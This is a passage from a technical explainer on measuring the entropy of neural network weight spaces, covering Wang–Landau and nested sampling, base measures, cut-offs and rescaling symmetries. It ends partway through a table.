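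Both teams also made the sampler less likely to enter regions of high loss, where most of the volume is. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this by starting from an entropy estimate that rises steeply outside the region of interest. They do not report values outside that region, because the starting estimate makes them invalid.

### Dividing the range among several walkers

A single walker can take a long time to cross a wide range of energies. Even with a perfect estimate of S, it moves up and down at random, so crossing m energy levels takes on the order of m² moves. Replica-exchange Wang–Landau sampling divides the range into overlapping windows and gives each window its own walker.

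From time to time, two neighbouring walkers propose to swap settings. Suppose walker 1 is at a and walker 2 at b, and both values lie in the overlap of their windows. They swap with probability

min(1, g₁(a)g₂(b) / (g₁(b)g₂(a))),

where g₁ and g₂ are their current estimates. The swaps let a setting travel through the whole range, although each walker stays in its own window.

Each walker's entropy curve is offset by its own unknown constant, so the curves have to be shifted vertically until they match where they overlap. Pakman and colleagues choose the shifts that minimise the squared differences in the overlaps and then average the curves there. For example, if one walker's curve has entropies of 5.0 and 6.0 in two shared bins and its neighbour's has 12.1 and 12.9, lowering the neighbour's curve by 7.0 gives the best match, and the averages are 5.05 and 5.95. For one network, Pakman and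 colleagues joined four curves covering test accuracies from 62.0% to 71.9%, with each window about four percentage points wide. An error in one join shifts everything beyond it, so comparisons across the whole range are less certain than comparisons within a window.

Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and with test accuracy inside a band ten percentage points wide. When a walker proposed a move out of its range, they rejected the move but still counted another visit to the current position. They flipped three to nine weights at a time, which gave an acceptance rate of about 40%.

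### How the data shape the curve

For random patterns labelled by another perceptron, Mele and colleagues found that the density of states is a bell curve centred on an error rate of 50%. This is because most settings are unrelated to the perceptron that supplied the labels, so they get each pattern right with a probability of about one half, as a coin toss would.

For images of handwritten zeros and ones, the curve also peaks at 50% but falls off almost linearly on both sides. Images of the same digit resemble each other, so a perceptron that gets one right tends to get others right. Errors therefore come in groups, and settings with very few or very many errors are more common than if errors were independent, like coin tosses.

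Many of their other results follow from a simplified picture in which all the patterns in a class sit at a single point. If the directions to the two points differ by an angle θ, a random perceptron gives both classes the same answer with probability roughly 1 − θ/180°. At 180° the answers always differ, so every setting gets either all the patterns right or all of them wrong. At 40°, about 78% of settings give both classes the same answer and so get exactly one class wrong. The error rate of these settings is 50% if each class has 30 patterns, and either 25% or 75% if the classes have 45 and 15.

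Mele and colleagues found this behaviour in artificial data made of two Gaussian clouds of points:

- With the clouds far apart in opposite directions, the density of states had two peaks, at the lowest and highest error rates, and unequal class sizes did not move them.
- With the clouds far apart at an angle of 40°, balanced classes gave one central peak, and unequal class sizes moved the peak away from the centre.
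- Wrong labels moved the peaks of oppositely placed clouds towards the centre. In the simplified picture, L wrong labels among P patterns turn error counts of 0 and P into L and P − L.
- With the clouds close together, the peak stayed at the centre whatever the angle.

The digit images behave like clouds of points at a small angle to each other. The average image of a zero and the average image of a one generally point in directions less than 90° apart. Unequal numbers of zeros and ones also move the peak, whereas class sizes have no effect on it with random data.

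To find out which features of the images matter, Mele and colleagues replaced them with random points from Gaussian distributions. One version kept the average image of each class and the correlations between pixels, while another kept only the averages. In both versions the peak moved with class imbalance much as it did in the other artificial data, so its position depends mainly on the difference between the class averages. Networks at the peak are no better than guessing, so this result is weak evidence about the far rarer settings with almost no errors, where finer details of the images may matter more.

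The shape of the curve also depends on the network. When the images were reduced from 28 × 28 to 10 × 10 pixels, the perceptron's curve had a sharper central peak and fell more slowly towards the ends. Adding a hidden layer and widening it brought the shape closer to the 28 × 28 curve. For networks that choose among C classes, the curve peaked at the error rate of random guessing, 1 − 1/C, which is 90% for ten digits.

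### Suppressed losses in the exclusive-or network

Yang, Arora and Bachmann measured entropy as a function of training loss for exclusive-or networks with different numbers of hidden neurons. With one hidden neuron, they found no parameter settings with zero loss. Such a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through functions that only rise or only fall. The sums for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same average as the sums for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no threshold can separate the two pairs. The loss can approach 1/6 but not go below it.

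Two hidden neurons are enough to bring the loss as close to zero as desired. The entropy curve for this network has main peaks at multiples of 0.25 and several smaller peaks that correspond to intermediate plateaus. As Yang, Arora and Bachmann added hidden neurons, up to 18, the smaller peaks and the dips around them gradually disappeared.

They interpret the dips as entropic barriers that slow learning, and suggest that the extra dimensions of a larger network let training go around them. A dip is an obstacle to a system in thermal equilibrium, which would rarely be found at those losses. But for gradient descent, low entropy may mean a steep slope, which it crosses quickly. In these networks, long delays occur on the plateaus, where entropy is high.

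Yang, Arora and Bachmann also saw no clear benefit from the smoother curve early in training. At the same learning rate, the network with 18 hidden neurons did better than the one with two only late in training, when its loss fell roughly as t⁻¹·² instead of t⁻¹.

### Running times

Even small networks need long runs. Pakman and colleagues gave each walker its own graphics processor. Every step tested the network on all the training images and 10,000 test images, so each walker took about 1.5 million steps per hour. For training sets of 300 and 600 images, each walker took between 412 million and 969 million steps. They write that some models took up to three weeks, but their table of running times lists 645 hours, almost 27 days, for the slowest.

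That slowest run was for a network with 151,862 two-valued weights, which have about 10^45,715 possible settings. A walker visits almost none of them, but the method can still work because it only estimates the relative sizes of neighbouring levels, and a sample of typical settings is enough for that.

Molecular dynamics also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues sampled a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, with eight parallel processes on four graphics processors. One million steps per process took about a day on RTX 4090 cards and 16 to 17 hours on the faster H100 cards. They estimate that convergence usually takes tens to hundreds of millions of steps. On the RTX 4090 cards, 100 million steps would take about 12 days if the estimate is the total for all eight processes, or about 100 days if it is for each process.

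The computation required also limited the quality of some results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran an image classifier with 43,604 weights for only 30 million steps. According to their published schedule, the correction was still at one fifteenth of its maximum when the run ended, so this entropy map is less reliable than a fully converged map. Their largest network has 1,005,001 weights. Other researchers have estimated learning coefficients for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, nearly 7,000 times as many.

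### Checks on the estimates

For very small networks, the method can be checked directly with random draws. In the exclusive-or study, simple random sampling was enough, and a combination of Wang–Landau sampling and a related method confirmed the results. For perceptrons with two-valued weights, the symmetry between k and P − k errors is another test. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (Bae and Jeong, 2026) compares a different sampler, used for the volume around a trained solution, with a theoretical result for a perceptron from a replica calculation.

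Larger networks allow only indirect checks, such as repeating the run. Pakman and colleagues published curves from four independent runs of one network to show how much the estimates vary. These runs used 30 training images, so they do not show the variation with 600 images, where convergence took longest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues repeated a run after one very narrow network gave an unusually shaped entropy map, and concluded that the shape was not due to chance.

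Yang, Zhang and colleagues also compared one entropy map with ordinary molecular dynamics at low temperature. They used a digit classifier with 362 weights, took the training loss as the energy and set the temperature to 0.005. The network settled at a loss of about 0.04. In the entropy map, most of the volume at this loss has a test accuracy near 0.76, and the test accuracy in the simulation slowly rose towards that value. The training loss was also falling slowly, which could have raised the accuracy by itself, but the accuracy still rose when they included only moments with a loss between 0.040 and 0.041.

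This agreement supports the estimated loss at which entropy peaks, but it does not test the size of the entropy differences. A direct test would compare the slope of the entropy map with the slope given by 1/T = dS/dE. At a temperature of 0.005, entropy should rise by about 200 per unit of loss around the point where the network settles.

### What a flat histogram can miss

A flat histogram shows that the walk has visited every energy about equally often, but not that it has explored all the settings at each energy. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, where each weight is +1 or −1 and the correct output equals the input. The settings (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) both fit. A walk that flips one weight at a time and must stay on settings that fit can never get from one to the other. It would find one solution instead of two, even though its histogram would be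 flat.

Larger networks may have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Pakman and colleagues' walkers were limited to weight settings with at most five training errors. If some groups of settings that fit the data are connected only through settings with more errors, a walker could stay in one group. Flipping several weights at once makes this less likely, as do exchanges between walkers that started in different places, but no exchange can take a setting beyond the five-error limit. Separate groups would matter most if they differed in test accuracy, because the estimated density would then depend on where the walkers started.

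Nested sampling approaches low losses in a different way, so it could reveal such errors. It starts with, say, 1,000 random settings and repeatedly replaces the one with the highest loss with a new random setting that has a lower loss. Each replacement shrinks the remaining volume by about 0.1%, so about 693 replacements halve it. This gives V(ε), the fraction of the total volume with loss below ε.

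Finding the replacements is the hard part. Nothing inside the allowed region indicates how close the loss limit is, so the sampler's moves often cross it and fail. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, notes that general-purpose nested sampling has seen little use beyond about 100 dimensions. He replaces the sharp limit with a soft one. Below a limit E, a setting with loss U gets a weight proportional to (E − U)². This weight falls smoothly to zero at the limit, so the sampler has a gradient to follow.

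Yallup tested the soft-limit method on a target with a broad region and a narrow spike that holds 90% of the probability. Tempering, which lowers the temperature in steps, missed the spike. Its estimate of ln Z was too low by about 2.3, or ln 10, as expected when a method finds only a tenth of the total probability. The soft-limit method found the spike in up to 500 dimensions, with average errors of about 0.2 or less.

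Yallup used the soft-limit method and tempering to compare two activation functions on five small datasets, using neural networks with 528 to 1,280 weights. The two methods' estimates of the difference in ln Z agreed to within 0.6. On a simple Gaussian target with 10,000 dimensions, however, the soft-limit estimate of ln Z was too low by 0.89 on average. The soft-limit method's number of steps down in loss also grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the number of steps in tempering grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

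## What an entropy difference means, and what fixes its zero point

Wang–Landau sampling determines entropy only up to an additive constant. Zhang and colleagues write that their entropy has an arbitrary zero point, so only differences between bins are meaningful. They shift each entropy map so that its lowest bin has the value 0. Yang and colleagues attribute the zero point to the algorithm and also treat only differences as physical.

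The constant drops out because each move depends only on the ratio of the densities at the old and new losses, g(E)/g(E′), and multiplying every g by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. In the eight-state perceptron, entropies of 50, 51.10, 51.10 and 50 would produce the same walk as the true values of 0, 1.10, 1.10 and 0. The molecular-dynamics version uses only the slopes of S, which adding a constant does not change either.

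The height of the raw curve mostly reflects the length of the run. In the seven-step walk of the previous section, each step added 1 to one of the four entropies, so their final values of 1, 1, 3 and 2 add up to 7. Setting the lowest bin's entropy to 0 makes maps easier to read, but it makes every printed value depend on that bin. If the sampler's estimate for the lowest bin is off by 20, all the other printed values are off by 20, although the differences among them are still correct.

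### Entropy differences as odds

A fair draw gives equal volumes equal probability. If two macrostates have entropies S₁ and S₂, a fair draw lands in the first e^(S₁ − S₂) times as often as in the second. The entropy difference ΔS is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds. A difference of 0.69 means odds of 2 to 1, and a difference of 10 means about 22,000 to 1.

If both macrostates have the same training loss, the same odds hold under the Boltzmann distribution at any temperature, because the factor e^(−E/T) is equal for both. If the losses differ by ΔE, the log-odds are ΔS − ΔE/T. At T = 0.005, for example, a macrostate with 10 more units of entropy and a loss 0.1 higher has log-odds of 10 − 20 = −10, so it is 22,000 times less probable than the other.

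These are odds between two bins, which can mislead when one bin is compared with many. Suppose one bin of test accuracy has the highest entropy and 200 other bins each have an entropy 5 units lower. Each of the 200 has only 0.7% of the highest bin's volume, but together they have 1.35 times its volume. Comparing "good" with "bad" test accuracy therefore requires adding up the volumes e^S on each side before taking logarithms.

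### Fixing the constant by counting

A network with d weights of ±1 has 2^d settings, so the counts of settings at each number of errors must add up to 2^d. Suppose a run on the eight-state perceptron ends with entropies of 7.30, 8.40, 8.40 and 7.30. The corresponding values of g add up to about 11,850, but the correct total is 8. Subtracting ln(11,850/8) = 7.30 from each entropy gives 0, 1.10, 1.10 and 0.

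Mele and colleagues fix the constant in this way. Their networks with one hidden layer have one weight for each link between neighbouring layers, so a network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output has 1,010 weights. Its total entropy is 1,010 ln 2, or about 700.

Physicists sometimes have a second condition. Wang and Landau, in *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, studied the Potts model. It is a grid of sites that each take one of Q values, and its energy is lower when neighbours agree. A grid with n sites has Qⁿ states, and exactly Q of them have the lowest energy, those in which all sites agree. One of these counts fixes the constant, and the other tests the result. On their largest grid, with Q = 10 and 40,000 sites, the total entropy is about 92,100 and the entropy at the lowest energy is 2.3.

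Such a test is rarely possible for neural networks, since the number of settings without errors is usually what the researcher wants to find. The total count fixes the curve near its peak, where almost all the settings are. The estimated entropy at zero errors depends on how accurately the sampler has measured the drop from the peak. With 100 two-valued weights and 50 random patterns, this drop is about 34.7 units, and a 5% error would change the estimated number of fitting settings by a factor of 5.7.

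Mele and colleagues also note that this method requires samples from the whole range of losses. Pakman and colleagues state the same sum rule for their networks but sampled only part of the range, so they use only relative values. Yang and colleagues also restricted their sampling, so they have no total to normalise by. Nested sampling avoids this problem because its results are fractions of the total volume from the start.

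Once the constant is fixed, the entropy itself is useful, not just differences in it. A count is either zero or at least 1, so the entropy is either minus infinity or at least 0. A normalised estimate of −3 for zero errors would imply about 0.05 settings, which is impossible, so either the sampling has gone wrong or no setting fits the data. Krauth and Mézard used the same bound to locate the capacity of the perceptron.

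The absolute entropy S also determines how rare a macrostate is. A random setting of the weights belongs to the macrostate with probability e^(S − d ln 2). The exponent is again an entropy difference, the macrostate's entropy minus that of the whole weight space.

### Real-valued weights have units

Real-valued weights fill a volume whose size depends on the unit of length. Multiplying all d weights by c multiplies every volume by c^d and adds d ln c to every entropy. An entropy of zero only means a volume of 1 in the chosen unit, and negative values are normal. For example, a cube with sides of 0.5 in 1,000 dimensions has an entropy of −693. If the weights are measured in tenths, the same cube has sides of 5 and an entropy of 1,609.

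The term d ln c is the same for every macrostate of a given network, so it cancels in entropy differences within that network but not between networks of different sizes. Suppose the good settings of a network with 100 weights fill a 100-dimensional cube with sides of 0.5, and those of a network with 200 weights fill a 200-dimensional cube with sides of the same length.

| Unit of weight | Entropy, 100 weights | Entropy, 200 weights |
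|---|---|---|
| 1 | −69 | −139 |
| 0.1 | 161 | 322 |

In the first unit the smaller network has the higher entropy, and in the second unit the larger network does.

Bae and Jeong divide the logarithm of the volume by the number of weights, to keep the scale interpretable as networks grow. This also solves the problem with units, because a change of unit then adds the same ln c to both networks' values. In the example, both have −0.69 per weight in the first unit and 1.61 in the second. But a small difference per weight can mean very large odds. In a network with a million weights, a difference of 0.001 per weight is a difference of 1,000 in the logarithm of the volume, or odds of about 10⁴³⁴ to 1.

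Another solution is to use a probability distribution as the base measure. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the distribution from which training draws its starting weights. The whole weight space then has volume 1 and entropy 0, and every other region has a negative entropy equal to the logarithm of its probability. For a Pythia language model with 31 million weights, they estimated a chance of about one in 10^360,000,000 that randomly drawn weights would land in the region around the trained network where predictions are almost the same as the trained network's. This is an entropy of about −830 million, or −27 per weight. They do not know how close this estimate is to the truth, but their method is much more likely to underestimate a volume than to overestimate it.

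### Planck's constant and the third law

Classical physics had the same difficulty with units. The state of n atoms consists of 3n positions and 3n momenta, so the volume of a macrostate depends on the units of length and momentum. Quantum mechanics supplies a natural unit of volume, because each quantum state takes up a cell whose volume is Planck's constant to the power 3n. Dividing the macrostate's volume by the cell's volume gives the number of quantum states.

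The third law of thermodynamics sets the zero point. As the temperature approaches absolute zero, a perfect crystal settles into its single state of lowest energy, and its entropy approaches ln 1 = 0. Chemists can therefore find the absolute entropy of a substance by warming it from close to absolute zero, dividing the heat it absorbs at each temperature by that temperature, and adding up the results.

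Real-valued weights have no natural cell size for counting states and no third law to set the zero of entropy. In a d-dimensional quadratic bowl, the entropy falls by (d/2) ln 2 each time the excess loss halves, and it has no lower limit. The classical theory of a vibrating solid has the same defect, since it predicts an entropy of minus infinity at absolute zero.

Two-valued weights are closer to the quantum case. At zero temperature, their entropy is the logarithm of the number of best settings, so it is zero only if there is exactly one. Many networks have a large number of best settings, so some entropy remains. Ice also keeps some entropy near absolute zero, because many arrangements of its hydrogen atoms have almost the same energy.

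Computers store weights with limited precision, but this does not provide a cell of fixed size for real-valued weights, because the stored values are unevenly spaced. The standard 16-bit floating-point format has 1,024 values from 1 up to 2, and another 1,024 from 0.125 up to 0.25. Counting stored values would therefore make small weights count for much more than they do under a uniform measure.

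### Identical atoms and interchangeable neurons

Suppose a partition divides a container in half, with n atoms of the same gas at the same temperature on each side. Removing the partition gives every atom twice as much room. If we treat the atoms as distinguishable, their total entropy rises by 2n ln 2. The Gibbs paradox is that the entropy rises even though nothing measurable has changed and putting the partition back restores the original situation.

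Physicists resolve the Gibbs paradox by dividing the number of states of N identical atoms by N!, the number of ways to order them, because swapping two identical atoms does not produce a new state. With this correction, joining two equal volumes of the same gas, each with n atoms, increases the entropy by only about ½ ln(πn). For n = 10²², the division reduces the increase from 1.4 × 10²² to about 26.

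Hidden neurons have a similar symmetry. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in weight space but leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer with h neurons has h! orderings. For 100 neurons this is about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷, and its natural logarithm adds about 364 to the entropy.

All the reordered copies have the same training loss and test accuracy, so dividing by h! subtracts the same amount, ln h!, from the entropy of every macrostate. This doesn't affect comparisons within one network, but it does affect comparisons between networks of different widths. For example, ln h! increases by 499 when the number of hidden neurons goes from 100 to 200.

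For gases, the division by n! is necessary to predict correctly what happens when containers exchange atoms. Networks do not exchange neurons, so whether to divide depends on the question. A probability must include all the copies, because a random draw of weights can land on any of them, while a count of distinct functions should include only one. A volume measured around a single trained network usually covers one copy. In a layer of 100 neurons, this alone makes the measured entropy lower than the entropy of all the copies by ln(100!), or about 364.

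Dividing by h! is exact only if no two neurons are identical. Take two hidden neurons that each have one incoming and one outgoing weight of ±1. They have 16 possible settings. In 4 of these the neurons are identical, so swapping them changes nothing, and the other 12 form 6 pairs. That makes 10 distinct networks instead of 16/2 = 8. With real-valued weights, the settings with identical neurons have zero volume, so the problem disappears. The formula for gases similarly fails at low temperatures and high densities, where the available quantum states no longer far outnumber the atoms.

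### The choice of base measure

Taking differences removes any factor that is the same throughout weight space, such as c^d or h!, but not one that varies from place to place. Suppose a network has one weight w, which lies between 0.1 and 0.2 in one macrostate and between 1 and 2 in another. The second interval is ten times as long, so its entropy is higher by ln 10, or 2.30. If we measure length in ln w instead, both intervals have length ln 2 and the entropy difference is zero.

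Both answers are correct for their own base measure. The first measure assigns equal volume to equal steps in w, and the second to equal ratios. Changing coordinates doesn't change the entropy difference if one converts the volumes along with the weights, because every probability stays the same. The difference changes only if one chooses a new base measure that is uniform in the new coordinates.

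Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that a suitable change of coordinates can make a flat minimum sharp, or a sharp one flat, without affecting any prediction. Practitioners often change coordinates for other reasons. Weight normalisation, for example, writes a neuron's weights as a scale s times v/|v|, the direction of a vector v. The length of v then doesn't affect the network, so every minimum has infinite volume in the new coordinates.

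In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of measure greatly affects the entropy in networks with one hidden layer. They describe each hidden neuron by a direction and a scale r, which combines the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights. The entropy they use is the same everywhere in these coordinates. If volume is instead measured by how much the network's function changes, each neuron contributes −(n₀ − 1) ln |r| to the entropy, where n₀ is the number of inputs, so with 784 inputs, halving one neuron's scale raises the entropy by about 543.

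The reason is that changing the direction of a neuron with a small scale hardly changes the function, so many directions correspond to nearly the same function. Portilheiro and colleagues compare this to choosing points in a disc by drawing the angle and the distance from the centre uniformly. Half of the points then fall within half the radius, which covers only a quarter of the disc's area.

Liouville's theorem gives physicists a strong reason to measure volume in positions and momenta, because a cloud of states that moves according to Newton's laws keeps its volume in these coordinates. Gradient descent does not preserve volume, since in a bowl-shaped loss it shrinks every volume towards the minimum. The best alternative basis for choosing coordinates is the noise. If every weight w receives random kicks of the same strength everywhere, as in idealised Langevin dynamics, the weights eventually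 follow the Boltzmann distribution with a uniform measure in w. If the kicks were equal in ln w, the measure would be uniform in ln w instead.

The initialisation distribution is another reasonable choice, but it can give very different results from a uniform measure. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and two small regions of equal ordinary volume lie at distances 30 and 35 from the origin. Their entropies are equal under the uniform measure but differ by (35² − 30²)/2 = 162.5 under the Gaussian measure.

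### Volume near the cut-off

Yang and colleagues use a box as the cut-off, limiting each weight to ±2/√N for a network of width N. Zhang and colleagues use limits of ±3/√m in some experiments, where m is the number of neurons in the layer. In others they fix the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, at 30. Making a box 1.5 times as wide adds about 0.405 per weight to its total entropy, or about 405,000 units for a million weights. This increase would cancel in entropy differences if every macrostate grew by the same factor, but macrostates can have very different shapes, so they may grow by different factors.

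In high dimensions, almost all the volume lies near the cut-off. Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% in 1,000 dimensions reduces its volume to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004%, of the original, so 99.996% of the ball lies in the outer 1% of its radius. The same is true of a box, where this fraction is the probability that at least one of 1,000 random weights lies within 1% of its limit.

This makes entropy differences very sensitive to the cut-off. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and one macrostate widens in proportion to the distance from the origin and reaches the edge of the ball, while another lies well inside. Increasing the ball's radius by 1% adds 1,000 ln 1.01 = 9.95 to the entropy of the first and nothing to that of the second, which changes the odds between them by a factor of about 21,000. With a million weights, the entropy difference would change by 9,950.

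Yang and colleagues report that their results did not change qualitatively across the weight ranges they tried. The cut-off had a larger effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Inside the box, their sampler found settings that memorise the training data and do badly on test data, but it could no longer reach them when they fixed the norm at 30. A cut-off can therefore determine which macrostates exist, as well as their relative sizes.

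The shape of the cut-off also matters. A box in d dimensions extends √d times as far along its diagonals as along its axes, so a thin cone around a diagonal has d^(d/2) times the volume of an equally thin cone around an axis. With 1,000 weights, this is an entropy difference of 3,454 units. A ball creates no such difference because it extends equally far in every direction. The macrostates of real networks spread over many directions, so the effect on them is probably much smaller, but a box still favours settings in which all the weights have similar sizes over settings with a few large weights.

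### Rescaling in ReLU networks

Some cut-off is unavoidable in networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues used this symmetry to criticise the idea that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones.

A network with two weights, f(x) = uvx, has the same symmetry. If the loss is (uv − 1)²/2, the minima lie along the curve uv = 1. The weights (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x. The curvature across the valley is u² + v², which is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second, so the same function can look flat or sharp. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum whose Hessian is not zero has equivalent minima with arbitrarily large curvature.

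They also show that volume without a cut-off cannot rank the minima, because the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume. The proof starts with a small box around the minimum in which the loss stays within the tolerance. Rescaling moves this box to another place where the network computes the same functions. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling also changes the box's volume, and a suitable α can make it arbitrarily large. If the layers have equal numbers of weights, the volume stays the same, but a large enough α moves the box clear of the original. Repeating this step gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume. The proof assumes that each layer has at least one nonzero weight.

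The difference between two infinite entropies is undefined, so we need a cut-off and should check what happens as the cut-off grows. For example, in the network f(x) = uvx with both weights between 0 and R, we can compare the settings where uv is within a small distance δ of 1 with those where it is within δ of 2. The strip around a target value t has area approximately 2δ ln(R²/t).

| Cut-off R | Area for t = 1, divided by 2δ | Area for t = 2, divided by 2δ | Entropy difference |
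|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.61 | 3.91 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 13.82 | 13.12 | 0.051 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.63 | 26.94 | 0.025 |

Both areas grow without limit, but the entropy difference approaches zero. Portilheiro and colleagues obtain the same limit with a soft cut-off. They add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, calculate the equilibrium distribution at a fixed temperature, and then let the penalty's strength go to zero. Dividing the volumes by their common diverging factor leaves a finite "renormalised" entropy, which for this network is the same for every nonzero value of uv. They caution that the result can depend on the kind of penalty, but consider the squared penalty natural because it matches the Gaussian noise of Langevin dynamics.

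In many ReLU networks, different functions have volumes that diverge at different rates. In a network without bias terms and with at least two hidden layers, the second hidden layer receives no negative inputs, so if all its incoming weights are negative, all its units are off and the network outputs zero. Scaling all the weights by any positive factor doesn't change this, so the settings that output zero include a cone whose volume grows like R^d. For networks with layers of equal width, the volume that Portilheiro and colleagues calculate for ordinary functions grows only as a power of ln R.

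As a result, the zero function eventually becomes the most probable, even if it fits the data badly. If a layer has 100 incoming weights, requiring all of them to be negative lowers the entropy by 100 ln 2, or about 69 units. In a network with 1,000 weights, making the cut-off about 7% larger raises the entropy of the cone by the same amount. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that the probability of the zero function approaches 1 as the penalty goes to zero, and call this neural heat death. In 512 simulated runs of a small network without any penalty, the number of networks with zero output grew over time, and the average loss increased.

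The theorem requires a loss that grows without limit when any non-zero output is scaled up, as squared error does. Cross-entropy fails this condition on data that the network can classify perfectly, because scaling up correct outputs lowers the loss. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to the classifiers that Yang and Zhang and their colleagues studied. But it does show that the entropy difference between the zero function and a good fit can grow without limit, so there may be no answer independent of the cut-off.

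Zhang and colleagues reply to Dinh's argument by measuring a whole set of settings instead of the surroundings of one minimum. They argue that scaling the weights does not change how well a network generalises, so the settings with the same performance form a cone that extends from the origin to infinity. Curvature within the cone depends on distance from the origin, so flatness alone is a poor measure of the cone's size and has to be combined with the norm of the weights. The volume of the cone inside a cut-off already takes both into account.

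This answers the argument about curvature well. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) changes the curvature by a factor of 50, but both settings lie in the same valley, and the valley's area inside a given box stays the same. For two cones inside a ball of radius R, the cut-off R cancels in the ratio of their volumes, because both volumes grow like R^d.

The cone picture is less exact for an entropy map, which also sorts settings by their training loss. In a ReLU classifier without bias terms that fits all its training examples, the cross-entropy falls as the weights grow, so each bin of the map contains only a slice of the cone. The slice's entropy depends on the cone's width and on how far from the origin the loss reaches the bin's value, so two equally wide cones can have different entropies at the same loss.

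Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, avoid the problem by assigning the volume to the function. They define P(f) as the probability that a network with random initial weights computes the function f. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they have the same P(f). The initialisation distribution supplies the base measure, the cut-off and the normalisation. Its width is still a choice, but practitioners already make it when they start training.

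Zhang, Reid and colleagues could estimate P(f) for a small network with seven binary inputs from 100 million random draws. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, so this worked only because some functions are far more common than the average. When they rescaled the weights of larger networks during training, the measured flatness changed abruptly but soon returned to a more typical value as training continued.

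### Bins in loss or in log loss

Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues sort settings into bins of equal width in ln L, where L is the training loss, because the interesting losses cover several orders of magnitude. A bin of fixed width in ln L covers a range of losses proportional to L. The entropy per unit of ln L is therefore

S(ln L) = S(L) + ln L,

where S(L) is the entropy per unit of loss. Comparing losses of 1 and 0.01, the two versions of the entropy difference disagree by ln 100, or 4.6 units.

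For a very small network, the choice between measuring entropy per unit of loss and per unit of ln L can change the conclusion. The single-weight classifier from the section on shrinking volumes has a density of states of about 1/L at low loss. Its entropy per unit of loss rises by 4.6 as L falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, so lower losses seem to take up more of the weight space, but its entropy per unit of ln L is nearly the same at both losses.

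In a large network the effect is negligible. In a bowl with a million weights, the entropy falls by about 2.3 million units between losses of 1 and 0.01, so a change of 4.6 makes no practical difference. The same is true of the temperature T, defined by 1/T = dS/dL. In a bowl with d weights, this slope is (d/2 − 1)/L for one kind of bin and (d/2)/L for the other. The second is twice the first with four weights, but they differ by only two parts in a million with a million weights.

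When two macrostates have the same training loss and differ only in test accuracy, the term ln L cancels in their entropy difference. The choice of scale for test accuracy raises the same issue, since one could use bins of equal width in the logarithm of the test error. Suppose the entropy peaks at an accuracy of 90% and the volume has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point around it. Logarithmic bins would move the peak by about 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, which is more likely in a small network, they would move it by about 2.1 points. Networks with two-valued weights have no such ambiguity if one counts the weight settings that give each number of errors.

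### Which comparisons are legitimate

An entropy difference gives odds only if both entropies use the same network, training data, base measure, cut-off and kind of bins. The table applies this test to some common comparisons.

| Comparison | Is it legitimate? |
|---|---|
| Two test accuracies at the same training loss, in one entropy map | Yes. The difference is the log-odds under a fair draw inside the cut-off. |
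| Two training losses in one map | Yes, for the stated bins. In small networks, the choice between L and ln L matters. |
| Values from two runs on the same network, with the same settings | Only after shifting one map so that the two agree where they overlap. |
| The same network with two different cut-offs | Not in general, because macrostates grow at different rates. |
| Entropies of two networks with different widths | Not if the zero points are arbitrary. Normalised values still depend on the base measure and on how one counts reordered neurons. |
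| The test accuracy at which entropy peaks, in two networks | Yes, if the measures and cut-offs are comparable, because the position of a peak does not depend on the constant. |

The unknown constants do not affect Yang and colleagues' main result, which compares test accuracies at the same training loss within one map. They also report that the advantage of high-entropy settings is larger in narrower networks. The constants do not affect this claim either, because it compares gaps in test performance across networks. However, the cut-offs differ between networks, because a range of ±2/√N allows weights twice as large at width 100 as at width 400. This is a sensible way to match the boxes, since wider networks usually start training with proportionally smaller weights, but a different rule could change how the advantage varies with width.

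## Why the largest region is called the equilibrium state

An entropy difference gives the odds of landing in one macrostate rather than another when weights are drawn uniformly at random, but training does not choose weights that way. Calling the largest macrostate the equilibrium state adds the claim that a system left alone will end up there and mostly stay there. Physicists support this claim with an argument about isolated systems, such as a gas in a sealed box. Researchers have applied the argument to neural networks, where some of its premises hold better than others.

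### The argument for a gas

Suppose a wall confines a gas to the left half of a box. If someone removes the wall, the gas spreads until it fills the whole box evenly, and it does not go back. It spreads because almost all possible arrangements of its molecules are nearly even, not because a force pushes them towards an even spread.

The first step is to give equal weight to all microstates with the same energy. An isolated gas keeps its total energy, so it can only move among microstates with that energy. By Liouville's theorem, the motion preserves phase-space volume, so if many copies of the gas start spread evenly over the microstates of one energy, they stay spread evenly.

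Volumes then differ enormously between macrostates. Only a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the arrangements have all n molecules in the left half, which is about one in a thousand for 10 molecules and one in 10³⁰ for 100. If two macrostates differ in entropy by a fixed amount per particle, the odds in favor of the higher-entropy one grow exponentially with the number of particles. The table applies this rule to networks with an entropy gap of 0.01 per weight. Two of the networks that Yang and colleagues studied had 116 and 362 weights.

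| Weights | Entropy gap | Odds for the larger macrostate |
|---|---|---|
| 116 | 1.16 | 3.2 to 1 |
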